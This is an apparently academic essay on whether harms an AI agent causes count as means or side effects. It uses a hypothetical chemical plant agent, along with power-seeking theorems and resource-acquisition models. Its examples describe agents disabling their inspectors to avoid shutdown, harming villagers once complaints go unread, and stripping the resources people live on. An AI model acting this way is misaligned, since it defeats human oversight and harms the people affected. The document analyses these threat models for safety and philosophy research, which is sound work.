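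Exact ties like this arise when the agent can add a harm to a plan, or leave it out, without changing anything else. Usually a harmful plan and a harmless one also differ in other ways, by much more than 0.02 units. Whether such a small benefit still has much effect on the agent's choice depends on how many plans the agent has and how their values are distributed.

### Many plans under a ceiling

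The calculation below does not come from the literature, but it uses only standard facts about the largest of many random numbers. Suppose the agent has *n* harmless plans and *n* harmful ones. Apart from the harm, each plan's value is a random draw from the same distribution. Each harmful plan also gets a bonus *e*, the benefit of the harm, and the agent picks the plan with the highest total.

Let the merits spread evenly over a range of 1. The best of *n* plans then falls short of the top by about 1/*n* on average, and the chance that it falls short by more than *x* is about exp(−*nx*). A harmless plan wins only if the best harmful plan falls short by at least *e* more than the best harmless plan does. The best harmful plan has the larger shortfall half the time, and the difference then exceeds *e* with probability exp(−*ne*). So

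P(a harmful plan wins) ≈ 1 − ½ exp(−*ne*)

At the plant, the plans could be production schedules, half of which use the moor duct and half the village duct. If their outputs are spread evenly from 81 to 101 units, a benefit of 0.02 units is a thousandth of the range, so *e* = 0.001.

| Schedules of each kind | Chance that a harmful one wins | Chance that it wins only because of the benefit | Average loss if the agent couldn't use the village duct |
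|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.88 units |
| 1,000 | 0.816 | 0.316 | 0.024 units |
| 10,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.500 | 0.020 units |

With ten schedules of each kind, the benefit hardly ever matters. The agent would lose almost a unit on average if the village duct were closed, but nearly all of that loss would come from having ten schedules to choose from instead of twenty. With 10,000 of each kind, the best schedules are about 0.002 units apart, so a benefit of 0.02 outweighs almost any difference between them. The agent then makes the villagers ill practically every time, although it could avoid this by giving up 0.02 units.

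Suppose the agent makes 1,000 such choices, each with a different village downwind and a new set of schedules. Practically all 1,000 villages fall ill, whereas about 500 would fall ill by chance if illness added nothing to production. The agent produces about 101,000 units over the whole series, and the illnesses contribute 20 of them.

### Why the plans have to crowd together

The result is very different if merits follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The chance that a harmful plan wins is then about

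1 / (1 + exp(−*e*√(2 ln *n*) / *s*))

When *e* is 0.001 *s* and there are a million plans of each kind, the chance is 0.501. The evenly spread schedules reached 0.816 with 1,000 plans of each kind. To match that here, the agent would need a number of plans with roughly 480,000 digits. If merits have an exponential tail with mean *m*, the chance settles at 1/(1 + exp(−*e*/*m*)), and more plans don't raise it. When *e* is 0.001 *m*, it stays at about 0.5003.

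The reason is the gap between the best plans, which economists have worked out for a different purpose. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) studies shoppers who choose among many firms selling the same product and whose tastes vary at random. In a large market, the amount a firm can charge above its costs is proportional to the expected gap between the highest and second-highest of *n* random draws. If tastes are evenly spread, the gap shrinks as 1/*n*. If they follow a bell curve, it shrinks much more slowly. Going from 10 firms to 1,000 halves it, and with a million firms it is still about a third of its size with 10. For an exponential distribution the gap stays constant, and for distributions with fatter tails it grows.

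A small benefit decides the choice when it is larger than this gap. With a million plans of each kind whose values follow a bell curve, the gap is around 0.19 *s*, almost 200 times a benefit of 0.001 *s*. With fatter tails, a few plans are far better than the rest, and adding more plans brings the chance of a harmful plan being chosen closer to one half.

A ceiling on the merits isn't always enough for magnification. Gabaix and colleagues include a distribution that stops at 1 but thins out so fast near the top that the gap shrinks only as 1/(ln *n*)². With *e* = 0.001 and a million plans of each kind, a harmful plan is the best only about 55 per cent of the time. So magnification requires a ceiling with many plans close to it. This is plausible for a plant that can't exceed its capacity and has many ways of nearly reaching it, but less so for an inventor whose best idea may be worth ten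 times the next best.

Another reason to expect a bell curve is that a plan's merit is often the sum of many small, independent influences, and such sums tend towards one. But this is little protection if the agent can choose the parts of a plan separately. If it can pair any schedule with either duct, every schedule has two versions that differ only in who breathes the gas. The two are again exactly tied apart from the benefit of the harm, so that benefit decides between them whatever distribution the schedules follow. An agent that can adjust more details of its plans independently will meet more of these ties.

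### Choosing in proportion to the exponential of value

Not every agent has to take the single best plan. A common alternative in AI is to choose at random, giving each plan a probability proportional to exp(value / *T*). The number *T*, which engineers call the temperature, determines how much the agent favours better plans. If two plans are otherwise tied, the one with the bonus is then exp(*e*/*T*) times as likely as the other. With a benefit of 0.02 units, the agent chooses the village duct with these probabilities:

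| Temperature | Chance of the village duct | Output lost per choice, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.5025 | 2 units |
| 0.02 units | 0.731 | 0.02 units |
| 0.002 units | 0.99995 | 0.002 units |

The last column is for an agent with a very large number of schedules spread evenly over the 20 units. As the number of schedules grows, its chance of choosing a harmful one approaches the value in the table instead of rising towards 1. But for a benefit of 0.02 to have little influence, the agent has to be so imprecise that it gives up 2 units on every choice, a hundred times what it could have gained from the harm.

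A result from mathematical psychology explains why more plans make no difference to this agent. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) studies a person who picks the most appealing of several objects, where each object's appeal is a fixed value plus a random term. Yellott imagines the person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then choosing again with several identical cups or glasses of each. It seems natural that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott proves that this holds in general only if the random term follows a *double exponential* distribution. With that distribution, the person chooses exactly as the agent with a temperature does.

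Yellott shows that if the random term can't exceed some limit, adding more cups eventually makes the person certain to choose the drink with the highest fixed value. The schedules at the plant behave the same way, with their other merits acting as the random term and the 0.02 units as a slightly higher fixed value.

### A small cost of harm

The same arithmetic favours the villagers if their illness costs the agent something. With 10,000 evenly spread schedules of each kind and a cost of 0.02 units, a harmful schedule wins only about twice in 100,000 choices. An agent that cared about the villagers just enough to give up 0.02 units for them would therefore almost never make them ill. (Whether a powerful AI with a concern this slight would spare humanity is a separate dispute, since sparing people could cost it far more.)

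In the more detailed model of the plant, the illness had a total effect on output of −0.03 units when officials might act on a complaint, and +0.02 units when they never would. With 10,000 schedules that make the villagers ill and 10,000 that don't, an agent that expects officials might act on complaints makes the villagers ill in fewer than one choice in a million. Once it learns that nobody reads the complaints, it makes them ill almost every time, although its expected output has risen by only about 0.02 units.

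When many plans have merits close to an upper limit, a small penalty for harm can make up for a shortage of harmless plans. Suppose the agent has 10,000 harmless schedules and 1 million harmful ones. With a penalty of 0.02, it still chooses a harmful schedule only about once in 22,000 choices. If the merits followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 units, the penalty would hardly matter, and the agent would choose a harmful schedule 99 per cent of the time because there are more of them.

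A cost this small prevents only harms with small benefits, so it would do nothing for the inspectors, whose absence is worth 2 units.

### Errors in estimating the benefit

So far the agent has known exactly what each harm is worth. In practice it has only an estimate, and choosing the highest estimate favours errors in one direction. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that somebody who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if no individual estimate is biased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

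V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

where "best" is the option that is truly best. The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last term is an ordinary estimation error, which averages zero, so the first term, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

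In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates err by a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, or 1.54 with ten options. The disappointment (the chosen option's estimate minus its true value) shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option is then easier to identify. It shrinks less quickly than they first thought, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart.

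The agent's mistakes therefore matter most when plans are nearly tied. Suppose it can use the moor duct, which it knows to be worth 101, or one of ten ducts that would each make a different village ill. Those ten are also worth 101, because the illnesses do nothing for the plant. The agent estimates the benefit of each illness with an independent error of 0.1 units. The chance that at least one of the ten estimates is above zero is 1,023 in 1,024, so the agent nearly always makes a village ill. On average it expects to gain 0.15 units by doing so, but the real gain is zero. Even if each illness made the plant 0.03 units worse off, the agent would still choose one more than 99 per cent of the time.

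This happens because the agent's estimates for the harmful plans are noisier than its estimate for the harmless one. If it were equally unsure about eleven ducts that were all worth the same, it would use the moor duct one time in eleven, and it would choose harmful ducts more often only because there are more of them. Unequal noise is common, though. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), a study of how candidates' quality is estimated, points out that a decision maker has noisier estimates for a group on which it has less data. Similarly, a plant that has always filtered its gas has plenty of data on filtering but none on sick villages.

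The errors may also share a cause. If the agent overrates how much a clear road helps its lorries, making people ill will look useful in every village. Smith and Winkler note that shared errors reduce the disappointment, because the plan with the highest estimate is then less likely to be the one the agent overrated most. But a shared error about the benefit of harm repeats from one decision to the next. Until it corrected its model, the agent would make somebody ill every time, or nobody if it underrated the benefit instead.

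Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with a prior, one's earlier belief about the values. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about their paper, gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One label reads 50 and is reliable. The other nine labels can be off by almost 20 coins either way, and the highest of them reads 60. A sensible person takes the reliable box, and the other nine turn out to hold 45 coins each.

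At the plant, this correction makes the agent's expectations more accurate but doesn't necessarily protect the villagers. Suppose the agent believes beforehand that an illness has an effect of about zero, give or take 0.01 units, and then estimates a benefit of 0.15 with an error of 0.1. The corrected benefit is 0.0015, which is a hundred times smaller but still above zero, so it still breaks the tie. If the agent instead believes beforehand that an illness has an effect of about −0.03 units, the corrected figure is −0.028 and it uses the moor duct. The villagers' safety therefore depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get one.

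More data doesn't always solve the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts accurately on past data from randomly assigned treatments but is wrong about the treatment it predicts to be best. The model predicts that this treatment will achieve more than half of the best achievable result, but it achieves nothing.

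How bad such errors get depends on their tails, just as the effect of a small benefit depends on the tails of the merits. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers maximizing a measure that differs from the real goal by a random error. If the error follows a bell curve, the measure loses its connection with the goal only very slowly. If large errors are much more common, as in a power law, pushing the measure higher can make the goal worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) adds that when the sum of two fat-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. If an agent's estimates of the benefit of harm had fat-tailed errors, it would mostly harm people for large benefits that don't exist, and a real benefit of 0.02 would make little difference.

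Errors also weaken the protection from a small penalty for harm. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the forum LessWrong, is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for how optimizing an imperfect measure selects for options whose scores are too high. If designers deduct points for the illness that the agent predicts, the agent will favour plans that cause more illness than it predicts.

### Is a harm that breaks ties a means?

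The formal tests give different results in the earlier example with 10,000 schedules of each kind, when the illness really is worth 0.02 units. By the removal test, the agent needed the illness in only half of its choices, because in the other half the best village schedule would have beaten the best moor schedule even without it.

The result of the guarantee test depends on the reference set. If the set contains only moor schedules, the agent intends the illness every time, because no moor schedule can match the winner unless the villagers fall ill anyway. If it contains every schedule, output passes the test alone, because another village schedule would be just as good if the winner's output were guaranteed. The illness then counts as intended only when it also passes alone, and this happens in the same half of the choices as in the removal test. The instrumental control incentive is always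 0.02 units.

The effect of the illness's usefulness is clear across the whole series of choices, even if it is hard to see in any one of them. If the illness stopped being useful, about 500 of the 1,000 villages would stay well. Similarly, a manager who hires only men whenever two candidates are about equally good could truthfully say that each man was well qualified and that hiring him meant giving up almost nothing, but the result would not be an accident. The benefit of the illness explains the pattern of choices because it counts in a plan's favour, which is how Bentham's direct intention works. On that ground, the illness is a means, or at least not a side effect, even when no single plan depends on it much.

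On the other hand, the agent would do very little to bring about the harm. It wouldn't give up 0.03 units to make a village ill, and a believer in double effect who thinks of a means as something a person is committed to will find that a very weak commitment. But this concerns how strongly the agent seeks the harm, and its past choices are poor evidence of that, since an agent that gained 2 units from each illness would also have made practically all 1,000 villages ill. Subtracting 0.03 units for each illness would distinguish the two agents. The first would then choose a harmful schedule about three times in 1,000, while the second would still choose one practically every time.

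## Theorems about power-seeking and what they say about intent

The calculations about schedules and ducts compared different plans for one fixed goal. A group of theorems about AI agents instead describes which choices in a fixed situation would be best for most goals. These theorems grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of *instrumental convergence*, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as staying in operation or having resources, because they help with so many different goals. The coffee robot that resists anyone who tries to switch it off is an example.

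If that is right, an agent could have a reason to disable its overseers whatever its final goals are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of that claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

### The average value an agent could obtain

The theorems use a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Each state has a reward, and a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The agent follows a policy that maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

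Turner and colleagues leave the rewards open. They assume only a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which stands for a possible goal, and define the *power* of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s* if its reward function is R, and E averages over the reward functions. The definition subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't influence that reward. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

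Suppose that nobody knows what the plant agent values. If the inspectors stay, they will close the plant for good. If the agent gets rid of them, the plant keeps running, and the agent can settle permanently on making paint or fertilizer. The closed plant yields some reward *r* at every step, which adds up to *r* / (1 − γ). Subtracting the first *r* and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ leaves *r*, so the power of the closed state is the average reward of a single state, which is 1/2 if rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. From the running plant, the agent moves to the better of two end states and stays there, so the power is the average of the larger of two draws, which is 2/3.

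Turner and colleagues say that one action *seeks* more power than another if the states it leads to have at least as much power on average. By this definition, getting rid of the inspectors seeks power.

### Two times in three

The rewards determine whether it is also the best move. Suppose the three end states are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, so rewards collected on the way don't matter.

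| Closed | Paint | Fertilizer | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Let the plant close |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Let the plant close |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Keep it running |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Keep it running |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Keep it running |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Keep it running |

If the three rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, all six rankings are equally likely, so avoiding closure is best two times in three. With ten products instead of two, avoiding closure would be best ten times in eleven.

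The power of the running plant is also 2/3, but the two numbers match only because the rewards are spread evenly. If we square every reward, the power of the closed plant falls to 1/3 and that of the running plant to 1/2. The chance that running is best stays at 2/3, because squaring doesn't change which reward is largest. The action more likely to be optimal can even lead to the state with less power. In an example from Turner and colleagues' appendix, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal two times in three. Everything the agent could do in the long run from the less powerful state is also possible from the more powerful one, but for most goals going through the more powerful state is a detour.

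### Why the count comes out this way

The general theorems don't assume that rewards are independent. If closure is best under a reward function, swapping the rewards of "closed" and "paint" makes making paint best. The swap pairs each reward function that favours closure with one that favours running, and no two share a partner. So among all the ways of rearranging a reward function's values among the states, at least as many favour running as favour closure. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most reward functions".

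The theorem assumes a symmetry between the options. Each policy has a record of how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. One state has at least as many options as another if some relabelling, which swaps states in pairs and leaves the rest unchanged, turns every useful record available from the second state into a record available from the first. The first state then has at least as much power as the second under most distributions of goals.

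A similar result for long-run average reward implies that optimal policies tend not to end up in any one particular end state. Shutdown is an end state because a shut-down agent can't leave it, so optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

These results assume that the agent acts optimally, and they cover choices it can't easily reverse. Irregular chance events can break the match between the two options. Turner and colleagues write that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

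### Agents that don't maximize

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They treat a decision-maker as a function that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of each outcome. It is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if a rearrangement turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If *n* rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

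Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. Like the plant agent, an agent that maximizes utility survives under four of the six ways to rank the endings by utility. A procedure that picks an ending at random also survives two-thirds of the time, whatever its setting. Another procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. Both procedures are retargetable, but one that always walks into the ghost isn't.

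Real training methods differ in how retargetable they are. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that is hard for AI systems because rewards are rare, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that explores the next three rooms can get either a key in the first room or a sword further on. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and conclude that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power.

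The generalized result explains power-seeking by the procedure that produces the agent rather than by the agent's calculation. It therefore applies more widely, but it no longer has any connection with the agent's reasons. The procedure that reads a number doesn't value anything, so it can't be keeping Pac-Man alive as a means to something else. It "tends to seek power" only because five of its six settings lead to survival.

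Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár also extended the analysis in 2023. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argue that an agent whose training was consistent with several goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Here the agent does have a goal, and they count over the goals that training could have given it.

### What a particular agent is after

Consider an agent for which paint is worth 10, fertilizer 5 and closure 0. It gets rid of the inspectors so that it can make paint. Without the fertilizer option, it would do the same, although the power of the running plant would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. The extra option makes the state more powerful without giving this agent any more reason to choose it. Keeping the plant running, however, is a means, because the agent can't make paint otherwise. In the terms of the formal tests, the agent has an instrumental control incentive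 on whether the plant runs. The theorem is about how many goals would make running the plant a means, but it is a means for this agent because of the agent's own goal.

Keeping options open can itself be a means for an agent that doesn't yet know what they are worth. Suppose the agent will learn the three rewards only after its first move. Closure is then worth 1/2 to it and running is worth 2/3. With only one product available, running would be worth 1/2, so the agent would give up any reward less than 1/6 to keep the second product possible. Its calculation matches the formula for power, which averages the best the agent could do over possible rewards. If the agent already has a settled goal, that average reflects only an observer's uncertainty about the goal.

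The model doesn't include the people who get hurt. The inspectors were my label for whatever leads from one state to another. If the ministry had called them home, the diagram, the powers and the two-in-three result would be the same. We could add states that record whether the inspectors are ill, but the reward functions would attach values to those states too. Because we treat goals symmetrically, a random agent would be as likely to value their illness for its own sake as their health.

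An agent can also gain power by accident. If it vents north and a storm blows the gas onto the inspectors' post, the inspectors leave and the agent can now make paint or fertilizer. It has gained power without choosing anything for that reason. An agent can also harm people without gaining any power. The villagers in the original example have no influence on the plant, so making them ill doesn't let the agent reach any new end state.

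### Power-seeking for a reason

The informal notion of power-seeking depends on the agent's reasons. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that very intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans. He thinks power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so an agent that pursues such an objective in ways its designers didn't intend will generally have an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power. One of his argument's six premises is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.

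In this sense, the agent that sends gas south so that nobody can close the plant is seeking power. The agent that benefits from the storm and the procedure that reads a number are not. Carlsmith's notion also includes the people over whom the agent gains power, who do not appear in the theorems.

Even if an agent seeks power as a means, harm to people can still be a side effect. An agent might take over the local electricity supply to run its plant and so cut off a hospital, although it gains nothing from the hospital's loss of electricity. The problem of closeness returns when an agent disables an overseer by making her ill, because it gains power from her absence rather than from her illness.

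### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if power would help most agents, it doesn't follow that they would pursue it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop new technology first.

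In the plant example, the agent could so far get rid of the inspectors without losing any reward. If doing so reduces its final reward by *c*, and rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of goals for which it is still worthwhile is 2/3 − *c* + *c*³/3. At *c* = 0.2 the share falls from two-thirds to 47 per cent, so most goals now favour closure.

Gallow also thinks the definition of power faces a dilemma. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is certainly useful, but so are trivial things like free birthday candles. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, because extra options take longer to consider and can make other people resentful. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin sees a gap even earlier in the argument, which needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

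Gallow calculates what an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires is likely to do. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or give it more choices later. By a bias he means only that the agent is more likely to choose an act than it would be if it picked at random from its options. He doesn't find a bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and he argues that having more choices later isn't the same as having more power in any ordinary sense.

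### What counting goals can show

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raised five challenges to the leading theorems. In the newest critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether the theorems support the claim that matters for catastrophic risk, that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He says he finds money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also compatible with any goal; for example, an agent might want to be in the best position to save the whales.

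Thorstad also objects to the counting. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, entering Dreamland is now best for most goals. Similarly, we could let the agent at the plant choose which of ten lamps stays lit after closure. There are then twelve end states, and if the ten versions of closure have independent rewards, keeping the plant running is best only one time in six.

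It would be strange if lamps made the agent so much more willing to let the plant close. One could reply that an agent would value the ten versions of the closed plant almost equally. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this reply abandons counting states, which produced the original result. The count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, just as the guarantee test depended on which variables the modeller chose. In practice, an agent that keeps running usually has many more distinguishable futures than one that is shut down. That makes the original count less arbitrary than the count with lamps, but it doesn't show that goals are spread evenly over those futures.

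Thorstad's third objection is about intent. If an agent's values favour shutdown, we learn little about what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements of those values don't, because "this agent maximizes her values and not involutions thereof", where an involution is a swap of rewards between states. He compares the agent to himself, deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values favour a crime. But he isn't lucky to have his values, since they came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn and weren't picked at random.

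Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are more likely than others, but they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic about what training can do. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to infect everyone with tumours for research. A model's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what it would do if it could act. His objection shows that an agent's behaviour can't be inferred from a count of goals, but how likely training is to produce goals that favour power remains an empirical question.

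### Power that every agent would pay for

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utility can depend on final outcomes in any way. He counts one situation as giving more power than another if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. He proves different results for different meanings of "wider".

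The strongest theorem concerns situations that widen, in every direction, the range of outcome probabilities an agent can bring about. Suppose that three outcomes are equally likely and the agent cannot change their probabilities. It then gets a resource that lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other two at 1/4 each. If the outcomes are worth *a*, *b* and *c* to the agent, and *a* is the largest, its expected utility rises by (2*a* − *b* − *c*) / 12. This is above zero unless the agent values all three equally. So every agent with any preference among the outcomes wants the resource and would accept a small enough loss or risk to get it.

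This is a claim about each agent, unlike the theorems about most goals. Even here, the agent gains from being able to make its own favourite outcome more likely, and its new ability to promote the other two is incidental. But if all three abilities come from the same money or energy, the agent seeks that money or energy as a means, whatever its goal.

Few real choices expand an agent's options in every way. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what randomly generated agents tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the second, it can give one outcome a probability of 3/12 and the other nine 1/12 each.

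| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which situation counts as more powerful depends on which kind of agent is more common, so judging this requires some knowledge of the agent's goal. Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting, unless they already expect to do very well without it or the costs are very high. In a world where even the strongest agents have rivals and seeking power is risky, the results would predict much less.

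He also leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from somebody else. In his example, some friends are ordering pizza, and each would accept any toppings the others suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. But if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way, one could get his choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. The inspectors and the plant agent are in that position, so the inspectors' loss of control is part of what the agent needs. Turner and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet formally understand when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

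## Taking the resources people live on

The inspectors lose control because the plant agent needs control for itself. People with no control worth taking may still own or occupy something the agent can use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this point in an often-quoted remark in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He wrote that an AI may neither hate nor love people, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

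### Indifference and use

According to the remark, the AI doesn't value people's lives or deaths for their own sake, but it has a use for what people consist of. In Bentham's terms, the harm isn't ultimately intentional, because the AI doesn't want it for its own sake, but it could still be mediately intentional, meaning intended as a means.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky imagines an AI with machines that build things atom by atom, which let it rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He says this will kill everyone unless the AI considers the effects on living things when it chooses the new arrangement. People die in this example because the AI's goal makes no exception for the matter they are made of.

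A later version, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes, puts more weight on the use of people as material. An AI that wants only paperclips could make some out of people, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer. The AI therefore has the same reason to take apart a person as it has to take apart a rock.

An agent can also destroy what people live on without using any of it. It may ruin their surroundings as a by-product of its industry, or drive them out because they compete with it. Suppose the chemical plant stands beside a lake that gives the villagers their only drinking water, and consider three separate situations:

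- **Use.** Leaving the lake alone is worth 100 units. Pumping it dry and using the water in production is worth 103.
- **By-product.** Treating the plant's waste is worth 100. Dumping the waste untreated in the lake is worth 103.
- **Rivalry.** The villagers are about to open a competing plant, which will reduce the agent's output from 100 to 97. Poisoning the lake uses up 1 unit of output but makes the villagers move away, so it is worth 99.

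| Situation | Value of the plan if the villagers had another well | What makes leaving the lake alone just as good? | Does the agent intend the villagers to lack water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 103, still better than 100 | The plant has the extra water anyway | No |
| By-product | 103, still better than 100 | The plant has the extra output anyway | No |
| Rivalry | 96, worse than 97 | The villagers lack water anyway, or leave anyway | Yes |

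The second column applies the removal test and the third applies the guarantee test. The two tests agree in all three situations. Both classify using up the lake the same way as polluting it, although pumping a lake dry looks much more deliberate than spoiling it. The agent intends to have the water but doesn't intend the villagers to go without, since their thirst adds nothing to production.

Cases where the agent uses people's bodies are harder. Suppose the agent wants the carbon in them. If it were going to have the same amount of carbon anyway, it would have no reason to take anybody apart, so getting the carbon passes the guarantee test by itself and the deaths stay out of the smallest set. By this reasoning, the agent doesn't intend to kill the people it turns into paperclips. That is as absurd as the explorers in Foot's cave saying they only wanted the fat man in small pieces. The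 death is much closer to what the agent wants than it is when the agent takes a well, because a villager can find another well but can't survive losing the carbon in her body. Quinn's distinction gives a more sensible answer, because the agent needs its victims as material.

### An agent with no interest in a region

In 2015 the physicist Frank Tipler claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs will leave people alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares 2016) presents a model for assessing claims like this. Thorstad includes the work among the power-seeking theorems he examines, but the model concerns one agent with a fixed goal and doesn't count goals.

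The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can also produce resources for use elsewhere. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the regions. It is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same value to all of that region's possible states.

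A *cheap lunch* is a way of acting in a region that produces something new and returns whatever resources it needs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter and requires the agent to get its resources back at every step. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can have a cheap lunch there with resources it isn't using, taking the lunch never makes it worse off, so at least one of its best strategies takes something from the region.

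That result only makes taking permissible for the agent. A stronger theorem covers the case where the resources are useful. Let

- *u* be the most the agent can achieve in all other regions without resources from this one,
- *b* be what it can achieve there with the resources from a cheap lunch, and
- Δ be the largest difference that the state of this region can make to its utility.

If *b* > *u* + Δ, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. For an indifferent agent, Δ is zero, so any useful gain is enough. Such an agent is certain to leave the region alone only if taking the resources would lower its score.

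Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit for good. Changing a 0 to a 1 or back takes one unit of energy. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose people live in a region with the pattern 0110, and the only other region contains 0000. If the agent uses only the other region, it can burn two bits there and turn the remaining two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in the people's region, it can turn all four bits in the other region into 1s, for a score of 4. An agent indifferent to the people's region will therefore burn all of it. If the agent lost *v* points whenever the pattern 0110 changed, it would spare the region when *v* was more than 2 and burn it when *v* was less.

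The people may lose their home even if the agent cares about the region in some other way. An agent that wants 1s there too will set bits to 1 or burn them until at most one 0 is left, which destroys the particular order of two 0s and two 1s that the people need.

The model also formalizes the question of whether other resources would lead the agent to leave the earth alone. Asteroids may be a better source of energy than the earth, but the agent can mine both, so anyone who argues that it will spare the earth has to show that stripping the earth as well isn't worth the trouble. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about 100 million more. By the same reasoning, they argue that the agent will trade with people as long as trade brings in more than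 taking people's resources.

These theorems prove less than the discussion around them suggests. They show only that the agent takes some action that produces resources, which could be installing a single solar panel in a desert. Only in the bit example does the agent consume nearly everything, because every bit has a use and burning one takes no resources. The agent is also practically omniscient, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and the people in its path don't do anything.

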